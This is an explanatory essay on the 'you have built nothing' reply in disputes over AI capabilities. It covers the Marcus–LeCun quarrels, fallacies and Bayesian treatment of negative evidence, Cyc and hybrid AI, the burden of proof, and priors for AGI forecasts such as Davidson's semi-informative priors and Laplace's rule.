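# Burden of proof and the weight of working demonstrations in arguments about AI capabilities

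## What is the "built nothing" argument, and who makes it?

The "built nothing" argument is the reply that a critic's objection deserves little or no weight because the critic has never made a working artificial intelligence (AI) system. It does not address the objection itself. Disagreements about AI are often about capability claims, which are claims that a system can do a particular kind of task under stated conditions. People argue over these claims using demonstrations and theoretical critiques. In a demonstration, a working system does the task before others, live, in a recording or in a published result. A theoretical critique is an argument from principles, mathematics or known failures that a system or method cannot do the task. In this report, builders are the people who make the disputed systems, and critics are those who argue that a system or method is limited. Some critics also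 build systems.

### The exchange of 2018

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, has heard the "built nothing" argument more than once, most famously in late 2018 from Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. They were arguing about deep learning, which LeCun helped pioneer. Deep learning trains large layered networks of simple numerical units on examples instead of having programmers write rules.

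In January 2018 Marcus published a paper listing ten problems with deep learning, including its need for large amounts of data and its weakness at extrapolating beyond the examples it has seen. Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) reported that the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich answered a day later by citing a demonstrated result, that deep learning translated between languages better than anything the older, rule-based AI had produced. LeCun agreed with Dietterich and said the number of valuable recommendations Marcus had made was "exactly zero".

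The quarrel resumed in November, after Marcus tweeted an interview in which Yoshua Bengio, another deep-learning pioneer, called for extending the technique to reasoning and causality. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), an essay in Nautilus, Marcus wrote that LeCun responded by claiming that Marcus hated deep learning, that he "had no right to speak critically" because he did not develop algorithms himself, and that he had seen the technique's merits only in the past few days.

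Those words are Marcus's paraphrase. LeCun's tweets, as quoted by participants in a later online discussion, were worded differently. In one he challenged Marcus to "stop making a career of criticizing it without proposing practical alternatives". In another he wrote that "the ability to criticize is not contingent on proposing alternatives", and that only credit for a solution depends on proposing one. The challenge opened with a mock welcome to the deep-learning camp, which matches Marcus's complaint about the supposed late conversion, so this is probably the exchange he was paraphrasing. If so, his version is harsher than the original, but understandable, since being told to stop criticising until he had an alternative could easily sound like being told to be quiet. In Synced's *AI Hasn’t Found Its Isaac Newton* (2019), Marcus said that LeCun was "attacking my credentials rather than the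 arguments".

LeCun had explained the reasoning behind his impatience in December 2017, in a dispute with Ali Rahimi, a machine-learning researcher. Accepting an award for influential earlier work, Rahimi had compared the field to alchemy because its practitioners could not explain why their methods worked. LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that working devices have almost always come before the theory of them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He added that the demand for theory had done damage, because researchers abandoned neural networks for over ten years, although they worked, when nobody could guarantee that training would converge on a good solution. He advised Rahimi to "fix it" by working on the theory of deep learning. Rahimi's prize therefore did not spare him the criticism, and a theorem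 would have answered it as well as a machine. LeCun wanted a contribution of some kind from both men, so "built nothing" describes his complaint only roughly.

### What they disagreed about

Marcus did have an alternative in mind, which draws on symbolic AI, where a program manipulates explicit symbols according to rules, much as people do in algebra. His example in Nautilus is the rule of logic that if P implies Q and Q is false, then P is false. The rule holds whatever P and Q stand for, including things that are new to the program. The weakness of classical symbolic AI is that somebody has to write down the rules and facts.

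A neural network contains no such list. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives and passes on a result, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network's outputs fit the examples. In the 2010s, networks of this kind became the dominant approach to image and speech recognition, where nobody had managed to write adequate rules. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus traces the rivalry between the two approaches back nearly 70 years and argues for hybrids that use both.

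Most disputes about AI capabilities are now about large language models, which are neural networks that learn from enormous quantities of text by predicting the next word or fragment of a word. They are usually then trained further to be useful and follow instructions. Builders often report what a model can do as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A benchmark score is therefore a published demonstration, and the two sides can dispute what it measures.

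### Later versions

By 2022 LeCun was saying publicly that large language models were necessary but not sufficient for human-level AI, which is close to what Marcus had said about deep learning. LeCun still dismissed Marcus in an interview for ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, saying "He has never contributed anything to AI" and adding that Marcus had never written a peer-reviewed paper on the subject. ZDNET then amended the article with five peer-reviewed papers that Marcus had supplied, most of them on commonsense reasoning. Marcus (2022), in *How New are Yann LeCun’s “New” Ideas?*, also pointed to experiments on neural networks that he had published in 1998. The papers refute the claim about publications, but they are not a working product. Marcus has to point instead to Geometric Intelligence, the machine-learning company he founded and Uber bought, which by his account used deep learning.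 He concedes that he is not an algorithm engineer.

LeCun gave his best explanation of why building matters in the same interview. Speaking of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a deep-learning researcher who says that others take credit for his ideas, LeCun listed several stages of work: having an idea, getting it to work on a toy problem, getting it to work on a real one, explaining in theory why it works, and deploying it. He thought most of the difficulty came after the idea. But a position paper of his own had prompted the interview, and he compared it to saying that the field needs rockets without being able to say in detail how to build them. He was working on parts of the design and acknowledged that they might fail. At that point, he too was criticising successful systems by arguing from principles, and his alternative did not yet exist.

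In 2025 Alfredo Canziani, also of New York University, complained online about "a clown who has never trained a neural net" and who felt "entitled" to criticize someone who had devoted a whole career to the field. Canziani did not name anyone. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) reports that Marcus took the post to be about him, called it "demonstrably false" and threatened to sue, and that Canziani then claimed not to know who Marcus was.

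*On Gary Marcus*, an undated essay on a personal website, makes a more thoughtful version of the argument. It accepts most of Marcus's criticisms of large language models, considers his deflation of hype necessary, and agrees that hybrids are the best approach for now. Its author still distrusts him because he has made the same criticisms for some thirty years and "hasn't gone out and built anything he's been discussing", while the people he criticises have produced one striking result after another. The author also holds against him the papers he wrote with Douglas Lenat, whose Cyc project tried to give a computer common sense in symbolic form and, in the author's judgement, failed. By this argument, Marcus would need a working hybrid, and a company that used ordinary deep learning would not count.

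### The same demand, made of forecasters

Critics can also demand a working demonstration. During the November 2018 quarrel, according to The Next Web (2018), Marcus offered to eat his hat if someone showed him "the deep net that can invent math and astronomy". Two days later, LeCun himself said that the field had deep learning but not yet artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with human-level intelligence, so it was clearly missing something.

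The "built nothing" argument against forecasters is that nobody has built AGI, so a prediction of its arrival rests on theory alone. Critics usually make milder claims. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI soon overtakes human intelligence. Ali Farhadi objected that the forecast "doesn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence", as The Star reported in *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Farhadi was himself a builder, as he was then chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a laboratory in Seattle. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls superintelligence "a quasi-political forecast" with little connection to scientific consensus. In the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, he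 also finds it suspicious that the most vocal forecasters are the people building the systems, and so treats a record of building as a reason to trust a forecaster less.

The "built nothing" argument applies differently to critics and forecasters. A critic of today's systems could in principle build a better one, but a forecaster who predicts an invention for a later year cannot produce it now, whether the forecast is good or bad. It is reasonable to ask the forecaster for other evidence, such as partial systems that should exist by now if the forecast is on course.

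### Four things the phrase can mean

"You have built nothing" may mean that the critic has no right to take part in the debate. That claim has no bearing on whether the criticism is correct. Marcus understood LeCun to be making it, but LeCun disavowed it. Canziani's word "entitled" comes close to saying the same.

The "built nothing" argument may mean *your criticism is false*. That is a claim about the system, so it has to be settled by evidence about the system. If a network needs a million examples where a child needs three, that is true whatever work the critic has done. *On Gary Marcus* plainly does not intend this meaning, since it grants most of the criticisms.

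The argument can also be aimed at the critic's preferred method: if hybrids worked, somebody would have built a good one by now. Marcus gave this reading some support in 2019, when he told Synced that he did not think what he wanted existed in AI yet. The lack of a good hybrid is stronger evidence if people tried hard to build one. Marcus says that most machine-learning researchers did not want explicit symbols in their models, and he cites a hybrid from the AI company DeepMind that did far better than a purely deep network would have done. Cyc, however, was a long and serious attempt at the symbolic half. Either way, the failure of a critic's remedy would not show that the criticism was wrong.

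The remaining meaning is *your judgement is unreliable*. Someone who has never had to get a system working may be bad at telling permanent obstacles from those that a few months of engineering could remove. This is the most defensible of the four meanings, and it matters most to listeners who cannot check the technical argument and have to decide whom to believe. It is also an empirical claim that past predictions could support or undermine.

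### Existence claims, impossibility claims and odds

How much a working system can prove depends on the form of the claim. An existence claim is that at least one case exists, for example that some neural network can play chess better than any human. One genuine instance proves it, and no number of failures disproves it. An impossibility claim is that no system of some kind can do a task, and one genuine instance refutes it. Marcus made such a claim in 1998 when he said that the small networks of the day could not generalise outside the space of their training examples. He was more careful about deep learning in general. In 2018 he granted Dietterich that nobody had formally proved any limits, and based his argument on a pattern of failures. For both kinds of claim, it doesn't matter who built the instance. If nobody has built AGI, the claim that AGI can exist is unproved but not refuted.

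Most evidence falls short of proof in either direction, and Bayes' rule describes how far it should move an opinion. In its odds form the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In symbols, for a claim H and evidence E:

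$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose the morning forecast gives a 20% chance of rain, or odds of 1 to 4. A colleague then walks into a windowless office with a wet umbrella. If that happens on 90% of rainy days and 3% of dry ones, the likelihood ratio is 30, and the odds of rain become 30 to 4, or about 88%. If the umbrella were dry instead, and the colleague carried a dry one equally often on rainy and dry days, the ratio would be 1 and the chance of rain would stay at 20%.

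Here the claim is "this criticism is right" and the evidence is "the critic has built nothing". If, to use invented numbers, 90% of people who make sound criticisms and 95% of people who make unsound ones have built nothing, the likelihood ratio is about 0.95, and a listener who began at 50% confidence in the criticism ends at 49%. If the figures were 30% and 90%, the ratio would be one third and the listener would end at 25%. The argument's strength therefore depends on how these two rates compare among actual critics, which the people who use it seldom show.

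The same reasoning applies to the complaint about thirty years of repetition. If a critic would have published the same objection whatever the systems could do, its repetition has a likelihood ratio near 1, so a listener learns little from the fact that Marcus still objects. The failures he points to are separate evidence. In Nautilus, for example, he cites an image-recognition network that mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough, and that result has the same likelihood ratio whoever reports it.

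## Is "you have built nothing" a fallacy?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems better than it is. "You have built nothing" is a fallacy by this definition if the speaker means that the critic has no right to speak, or that the criticism must be false. If the speaker means that the critic's favoured method has produced no system, or that the critic is a poor judge, the argument can be good or weak, depending on facts about AI research that the speaker usually leaves out.

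### "You have no right to criticise"

Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The critic has never built a working AI system.
2. Only people who have built one may criticise other people's.
3. So the critic may not criticise them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but there is little reason to accept premise 2. Samuel Johnson rejected a similar premise in 1763, as James Boswell records in *Boswell's Life of Johnson, 1763*. Boswell and two friends had published a pamphlet against a tragedy called *Elvira*. One of the friends later felt that they had hardly any right to abuse it, since they could not have written one nearly as good. Johnson told Boswell that this reasoning was unsound, because "you may scold a carpenter who has made you a bad table" even if you cannot make one yourself.

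Johnson's example works because anyone who eats at a table can tell that it wobbles. A diner is less well placed to say that no carpenter could ever make a good table out of pine. Critics of AI make both sorts of claim. When Marcus cites a network that mistook a school bus for a snowplough, he is pointing out a visible fault, like the wobble. His claim that deep learning alone will not lead to human-like AI is about the limits of a method, like the claim about pine, and some experience of building AI systems might help in judging it. It is therefore reasonable to ask how good his judgement is, but he is still entitled to make the claim.

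The argument from standing often works by embarrassing people. John Locke described appeals to authority in 1690, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests he was thinking of people who defer to someone of higher rank out of modesty or shame. Canziani's complaint about the "entitled" critic is an appeal of this kind, and it gives the listener no reason to think the criticism is wrong.

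### "Your criticism is false"

1. The critic has never built a working AI system.
2. So what the critic says about AI systems is false.

Rejecting a criticism because the critic has built nothing is an *ad hominem* argument, meaning one that uses something bad about a person as a reason to reject the person's view. It would work only if people who have built nothing never made true criticisms, and nobody believes that. In the encyclopedia's example, people dismiss Thompson's plan for some wetlands because she was once arrested for hunting without a licence, but her plan may still be very good. Critics can make the same mistake by rejecting a company's test results because it sells the AI system being tested. The company's interest in good results is a reason to check them, but it does not make them false.

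In a milder version, the critic must accept the existing method or propose a better one. LeCun's challenge to Marcus in 2018 came close to this. Locke called this move the argument from ignorance, and ICAR's *Argument from Ignorance* quotes his definition of it as requiring an opponent to accept what is offered as a proof "or to assign a better". He objected that another man is not shown to be right "because I know not a better". For example, a patient can know that a drug has not helped without knowing which drug would.

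Leibniz thought Locke was too strict, because it can be reasonable to hold an opinion until somebody shows it is false. ICAR adds that people who have to act often do this and adopt the only proposal they have. That seems right for decisions. A company that has to release a translation program this year will use a flawed neural network if nobody offers anything better, even if its managers accept all the criticism of it.

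### "Your method has produced nothing"

1. If the critic's preferred method worked, somebody would have built a good system with it by now.
2. Nobody has.
3. So the method does not work.

This argument is valid by the same rule of logic that Marcus used as his example in Nautilus. Its weak point is premise 1, because a method that works might still have produced nothing if few people tried it.

Textbooks now use "argument from ignorance" for a different mistake than Locke did. They mean concluding that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it, or false because nobody has proved it. The stock example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." But scientists often draw conclusions from a lack of evidence. If careful trials of a drug find no toxic effects, that is a good reason to think the drug is not toxic.

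Hahn and Oaksford use Bayes' rule to explain the difference in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (2006). A trial that finds no harm is informative if it would probably have detected the harm. The argument about ghosts is poor because nobody has a test that would reliably detect a ghost, and ghosts were unlikely to begin with. The fault is in the argument's content, and other arguments of the same form can be convincing. Their earlier paper, *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004), described the textbook examples as "not unsound but simply weak".

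The same calculation applies to a method that has produced no good system. Let W be the claim that the method works, and N the observation that no good system has appeared. A method that does not work cannot produce a good system, so P(N | not W) is 1 and the likelihood ratio is P(N | W), the probability that a working method would have produced nothing so far. This probability is close to 1 if hardly anyone has tried the method, and falls as people put more serious effort into it.

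Suppose a listener starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. If researchers have made little effort, P(N | W) might be 0.95, and the odds become 0.95 to 1, or 49%. If they have made a great effort, P(N | W) might be 0.3, and the odds become 0.3 to 1, or 23%. A listener who started at 80% would end at 79% if the effort was little and 55% if it was great. These inputs are invented, but they show that the lack of a good system can lower a listener's confidence by very little or by a lot, depending on how hard researchers have tried to build one.

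Many small efforts can add up to a large one. If each had a 5% chance of success and they were independent, about two dozen failures would bring P(N | W) down to 0.3. In practice they are rarely independent, and if twenty-four teams all make the same mistake, their failures provide little more evidence than one team's.

The calculation also depends on whether a success would have become known. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, discuss a train timetable that does not list Hatfield among the stops. Timetables are meant to be complete, so the train almost certainly does not stop there. A newspaper archive with no mention of a secret treaty is much weaker evidence that there is no treaty. They gave 72 students arguments based on a timetable, a newspaper archive, a library catalogue and hospital notes, and the students' ratings of negative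 evidence varied with the kind of record. The public record of AI research is somewhere between the timetable and the newspaper archive. Companies keep some of their methods secret, so a good hybrid could exist without outsiders knowing how it works, but a company with a much better system would usually want to sell it.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to this account because scientists who study the distant past draw conclusions from missing evidence even when they did not strongly expect to find any. Brewer thinks they are justified because the gap gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. This is good advice for AI too, since "why has nobody built one?" is a more useful question than "has anybody built one?". But the objection is stronger against a rule that missing evidence counts *only* when finding it was highly likely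 than against this account. In the calculation above, a failed search that had a 5% chance of success still counts a little.

### How much does Cyc count against symbolic AI?

Lenat started Cyc, the best-known case of a great effort, in 1984 and had people write common sense down, fact by fact and rule by rule. Lenat (1995) lists some of what it had to contain: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, although half a table is not a table. Books rarely mention such things because every reader knows them.

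According to an essay by Yuxi Liu, excerpted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Lenat predicted that once Cyc had enough hand-coded knowledge, it would learn by reading ordinary text and running its own scientific experiments. He repeatedly forecast that this breakthrough was near, but it never came, even after the project had taken some 2,000 person-years and $200 million and accumulated about 30 million assertions.

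In 1986 Lenat estimated that completing Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. The project used about as much labour as his higher estimate and, even if rules and assertions are not quite the same thing, produced far more of them than he had planned. If his plan had been sound, it should probably have succeeded. A listener might reasonably put P(N | W) at 0.1, which would reduce a 50% belief in the plan to 9%. Marcus himself wrote in his tribute, *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, that Lenat was the first "to try really hard" to make symbolic AI work, which is evidence that the attempt was serious.

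Cyc's makers did build something. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc had flagged a possible case of insider dealing. Cyc had found from an organisational chart that two people had sat next to each other years before, and inferred that they knew each other. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* names the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the organisations that sought Cyc's help. But Cyc did not become generally intelligent. Liu's *Cyc* finds "no evidence" that it did, and says the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, made matters worse. Secrecy makes the lack of evidence a little less telling, but Lenat had every reason to show off a breakthrough if he had one.

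So Cyc is strong evidence against one method, hand-coding common sense until the machine could learn for itself. Marcus recommends hybrids (neurosymbolic AI), and how far Cyc's failure counts against them depends on why Cyc failed. *On Gary Marcus* offers the explanation that common sense is practically impossible to list by hand, but that a network could in theory learn it from enough text. If so, a hybrid could get its common sense from the network and use rules for the steps where rules are reliable, and Cyc's failure would hardly count against it. But if Cyc failed because explicit rules are too brittle for everyday life however they are obtained, hybrids have the same problem. The essay suggests that this may also be true. Near the end of his life, Lenat argued for building something like Cyc into large language models.

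### Did the money follow the results?

Supporters of neglected methods can reply that nobody funded a proper attempt. If the distaste for explicit symbols that Marcus describes kept money and talent away from hybrids, then P(N | W) is nearer 0.95 than 0.3, and the lack of a good hybrid is only weak evidence against them. The history of neural networks supports this reply. Researchers abandoned them for years, as LeCun complained in 2017, and anyone who concluded from that neglect that the method didn't work would have been badly wrong.

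The counter-reply is that funding followed results. *On Gary Marcus* argues that neurosymbolic systems are scarce because they have never produced anything as impressive as neural networks have, and criticizes Marcus for treating this scarcity as a conspiracy or a personal insult. The explanation is plausible, since funders and students tend to go where the successes are, but it can lead people to count the same evidence twice. If small early trials went badly and funders then left, the trials are evidence against the method, and the funders' departure adds little for anyone who knows about the trials. Later years without results add almost nothing, because nobody is trying once the funding is gone.

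The "starved of money" reply is weaker for hand-coded symbolic AI than for hybrids. Cyc's $200 million over 40 years is about $5 million a year, enough for some 50 people at a time. Few research projects get that much for that long. The relevant comparison is with what the method would have needed if it worked, not with the far larger sums companies now spend on neural networks, and Lenat's estimate suggests that Cyc had enough. Neural networks needed much faster computers than money could buy in the 1990s. A hybrid that depends on a good language model could not have had a fair trial until good language models existed, so decades of failure before then are weak evidence against it.

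People sometimes reverse the argument and say that deep learning must be the right approach because every alternative has failed. The philosophers of science Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger studied this kind of reasoning in physics, where supporters of string theory rely on it. In their probabilistic model, repeated failure to find an alternative suggests that few alternatives exist, which raises the probability of the remaining theory. They conclude that the argument is valid in principle but cannot by itself show whether the increase is large or tiny. A further difficulty for AI is that all the methods people have tried so far might fall short of human-level intelligence. Cyc's failure could therefore make hand-coding less likely to succeed without making deep learning much more likely to succeed.

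### Has anyone built a hybrid?

The claim that nobody has built a good hybrid, granted so far, is also in dispute. Many recent systems combine neural networks with symbolic tools. When a chatbot writes and runs a short program to do a sum, it passes the arithmetic to software that follows explicit rules. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, uses a language model to suggest extra points and lines for a geometry problem and a rule-based engine to work out what follows from them.

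Marcus can count these as examples of what he had recommended. His opponents can answer that the people who made them were mostly builders of neural networks and that the symbolic parts are ordinary software. *On Gary Marcus* contains both positions. It calls language models' ability to turn text into structured data for other programs a revolution, but also says that the only progress towards Marcus's goal has come from the methods he does not advocate.

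Researchers can test some of this disagreement by removing the rule-based part of a hybrid system and measuring how far its performance drops. If it drops a lot, the combination works for that task, whoever built it. That would show that at least one hybrid does something useful. It would not settle who deserves the credit or whether hybrids will reach human-level intelligence, the question Marcus and his opponents care about most.

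### "You are a poor judge"

1. The critic has never built a working AI system.
2. People who have never built one usually judge what AI can do less well than people who have.
3. So a listener who knows nothing else about the critic should give the critic's judgement less weight.

This argument is about the critic, but it is not a fallacy. The conclusion is modest, and it follows if premise 2 is true. People reason the same way when they trust a structural engineer over a passer-by about a crack in a bridge. Hahn, Harris and Corner point out in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional ways of evaluating arguments ignore how reliable the source is, whereas a Bayesian account can include it.

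Ordinary readers take a source's reliability into account. In another experiment by Hahn and colleagues, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues and rated how convinced one of the speakers should be, from 0 to 10. Some arguments relied on a good source, such as a research body, and others on a poor one, such as passers-by interviewed on television. The average rating was 5.58 with good sources and 3.21 with poor ones. Changing the speaker's initial opinion from "sort of believed" to "fairly convinced" moved the average by only 0.15. So "you have built nothing" is likely to persuade people who take building as a sign of reliability, whether or not it should.

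Whether they should take it that way depends on the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on an authority from the wrong field, and against picking only some of the authorities when they disagree. Marcus's claim that children learn from far fewer examples than networks do is partly about children, and a psychologist may know more about them than an engineer does. Builders also disagree with one another. LeCun, for instance, doubted that large language models are enough for human-level AI, so a listener who defers to builders still has to decide which ones to believe.

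Premise 2 is a factual claim, and past forecasts can show whether builders judge better. A critic can earn trust without building anything, for instance by proposing tests or making bets. The critic's record matters less when the listener can check the criticism directly. If Marcus publishes a question that a chatbot gets wrong, anyone with access to that version can ask it the same question.

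## Who carries the burden of proof?

The burden of proof is the duty to give reasons or evidence, and a side that fails in this duty loses by default. A builder who tells a critic "You have built nothing" is often trying to shift the burden, so that the builder need not answer until the critic has a working system. Assigning a burden of proof works well in courts and tolerably in debates. It works badly in forecasting, where stating a probability is usually better, but it is useful when somebody has to decide whether to let people use a system.

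### From the courtroom to ordinary argument

In a criminal trial the prosecution has the burden of proof, and the defendant does not have to prove anything. If the prosecution does not prove guilt, the court acquits. In most civil cases the burden is on the person who sues. The law also sets how much proof is enough. A civil claim generally has to be more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

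*Burden of Proof* (Walton, 1988) describes a customer who claimed compensation from a dry cleaner for a lost dress. She had lost the receipt, and the cleaner's books had no record of the dress. The judge ruled for the cleaner. The customer may have been telling the truth, but the burden of proof was on her, and keeping the receipt would have been easy.

Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop, applied the idea of a burden of proof to argument in general. According to *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007), most modern accounts start from his *Elements of Rhetoric*. Whately held that some positions have a presumption in their favour, which puts the burden on whoever disputes them. His examples include a defendant's innocence, a person's right to the property they hold, prevailing opinion and every existing institution. By a presumption he meant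 that a position has occupied the ground first and stands until somebody gives a sufficient reason against it, not that it has "a preponderance of probability" in its favour.

This makes a presumption a poor guide to which AI method will succeed. It depends only on which method is already established, so it would favour deep learning today and would have favoured symbolic AI when that was the established approach.

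Whately also thought there was a fair presumption in favour of the most eminent people in a field, which would seem to support builders, and a counter-presumption against it, because experts are biased towards anything that makes them look superior to the uninitiated. He thought the second often weighed as much as the first, and sometimes more. If a listener accepts both, they roughly cancel out, and the listener has to look at the experts' record or arguments.

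Walton treats the burden of proof as the strength of argument one side needs to persuade the other, and he says it can shift during a dialogue. In one of his examples, a member of parliament asks why the government has made their constituents the targets of "savage and unacceptable cutbacks". The government replies that it is doing its best to retrain employees. That may be true, but because the government doesn't challenge the word "savage", the questioner never has to justify it.

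Another of his examples, taken from Whately, is closer to the "built nothing" argument. A critic accuses a sportsman of barbarity for killing hares and trout, and the sportsman asks why the critic eats harmless cattle. A critic who starts defending eating meat has accepted a burden they did not have. Walton advises the critic to hand it back, because the sportsman has to show that eating meat is inconsistent with objecting to hunting. Marcus was in a similar position when LeCun told ZDNET that Marcus had contributed nothing to AI. He reasonably answered with five peer-reviewed papers, but the argument was then about his publications instead of language models.

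In disputes about AI capabilities, people should have to support their own claims. A builder who says that a system can review contracts reliably needs evidence that it can. A critic who says that no neural network ever will is making a much stronger claim and needs an argument for it. A critic who says only that the builder's evidence is weak has to explain why, but can do that without building anything.

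### A court needs a verdict and a forecaster does not

A court has to convict or acquit, so it needs a rule for cases where the evidence is inconclusive. In forecasting, no position has to win by default, because a forecaster can say 30% today and 35% next month.

Forecasters become less accurate when they use a default instead of the probability the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance that some system will exist by a given date, but a forecaster says 0% because the optimists have not proved their case. One way to score a forecast is to square the gap between it and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is 30%, a forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a forecast of 0%.

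It is also unclear who would have the burden of proof. "AGI will exist by 2036" and "AGI will not exist by 2036" are both claims about the future, and anyone sure of either needs reasons.

Alfred Sidgwick made a more general objection in 1884, which Godden and Walton discuss. A court has rules about presumptions and the authority to enforce them. In everyday argument nobody has that authority, so the only penalty for ignoring the burden is that the claim remains untested and an inquiring audience unconvinced. Telling an opponent that they have the burden is therefore "to request it as a favour". Walton (2014), in *Burden of proof, presumption and argumentation*, is more hopeful about the legal model and argues that students of argument can learn a lot from court procedure. That seems right for debates, because two people who want to persuade each other can agree on rules. Sidgwick's objection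 is harder to answer when strangers online argue about who has to go first.

### Stating a prior instead

One proposal is to state a prior (one's probability before seeing the new evidence) and the reason for it, instead of saying "the burden of proof is on you". Someone who says the burden is on those who want to pause AI development is assuming, without saying so, that AI belongs with ordinary new technologies, most of which did not need a pause. If they instead say "my prior is that new technologies should go ahead, because most have done more good than harm", others can dispute that classification, for example by arguing that AI belongs with nuclear weapons.

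In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky uses priors to examine his own doubts about forecasts that AI will transform the world this century. His first reaction was that such a claim was wild and needed very good arguments. He suggests that people who call a claim too wild usually have in mind some simple way of looking at it that makes it improbable. For instance, when a founder says their startup will be the next Google, the listener thinks of the many startups that weren't. That gives the claim a low prior, and the founder can then try to show what makes this startup different.

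The objection is that people can choose priors to suit themselves. Someone who believes a wild claim can say that their prior is high, so their opinion is as good as anyone's.

Karnofsky's essay shows how much the choice of prior can vary. He gave a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history. If humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human, and the future is about as long as the past, the prior for any one century is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If civilisation will last for billions of years, the prior is below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky replies that civilisation is young and changing fast, and that humanity might well found a stable civilisation across the galaxy within the next thousand centuries, which puts the chance for a given century at about 1 in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, raising that to 15% would take evidence with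 a likelihood ratio of about 176. Starting from 1 in 10 million, it would take a ratio of about 1.8 million. Each prior is one divided by a number of centuries, and the hard part is deciding which centuries to count.

People who state a prior can still choose a convenient one, but stating it lets others see the choice and try alternatives. Saying "the burden is on you" does not. How much the choice matters depends on the evidence. If two people start at 5% and 20% and then see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 50, they end at 72% and 93%, and both now think the claim is probably true. If the ratio is only 2, they end at about 10% and 33%, and most of their original disagreement remains. The evidence for long-range AI forecasts is often this weak, which may be why people argue so much about which prior to start from.

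### Davidson's attempt to find a neutral prior

Tom Davidson tried to set a prior for AGI using as little information about AI as possible. He did this in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Karnofsky then helped to run. As Karnofsky describes it, Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation when AI research began. Once a year this person learns how long people have been trying, how much they have invested, and whether they have succeeded. Davidson called the resulting probabilities "semi-informative priors".

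The table compares Davidson's figures with Karnofsky's probabilities for transformative AI. The last column shows the likelihood ratio needed to move from Davidson's best guess to Karnofsky's figure.

| By | Davidson's range | Davidson's best guess | Karnofsky's probability | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 1–18% | 8% | more than 10% | at least 1.3 |
| 2060 | 3–25% | about 13% | about 50% | 6.7 |
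| 2100 | 5–35% | 20% | about 67% | 8 |

The comparison is rough because the two forecasts were about slightly different things. Karnofsky meant AI that could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, which AGI would include. He concluded that the burden on people with detailed evidence about AI was not enormous. That is fair if one accepts Davidson's priors, since a ratio of 8 is well below the 30 for a colleague's wet umbrella in the earlier example about rain, and the 2036 forecast needed hardly any further evidence. At the bottom of Davidson's range, though, the prior for 2036 is 1%, and reaching 10% would take a ratio of 11.

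### Laplace's rule

The mathematics behind Davidson's approach goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which he used to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. The rule also works for a run of failures.

Suppose that each year has the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI, and that before anyone tried, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 was equally likely. For a given *p*, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaged over all the values of *p*, this is 1/(*n* + 1). The average probability of *n* + *m* failures in a row is likewise 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives the probability of *m* more failures after *n* have already happened, and subtracting that from 1 gives the probability of at least one success:

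$$P(\text{success within } m \text{ years} \mid n \text{ failures}) = 1 - \frac{n+1}{n+m+1} = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

Davidson's default start date for AI research was 1956, so by 2021 there had been 65 years without success. The rule gives a probability of success of 1/67, or about 1.5%, for the next year and 15/81, or 18.5%, for the next 15 years, to 2036.

That is close to the top of Davidson's range and more than twice his best guess. One reason to go lower is that the rule starts out absurdly optimistic. In 1956, with no failures yet, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 94% chance within 15 years. Starting from a smaller chance of success in the first year fixes this. If that chance is 1 in *k*, a simple version of the formula becomes

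$$P(\text{success within } m \text{ years} \mid n \text{ failures}) = \frac{m}{n+m+k-1}$$

With *k* = 2 this is Laplace's rule again. With *k* = 100 the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 8.4%, and with *k* = 300 it is 4.0%. Nobody can observe *k*, so a forecaster still has to choose it by judgement, and the objection about convenient priors still applies, though less strongly.

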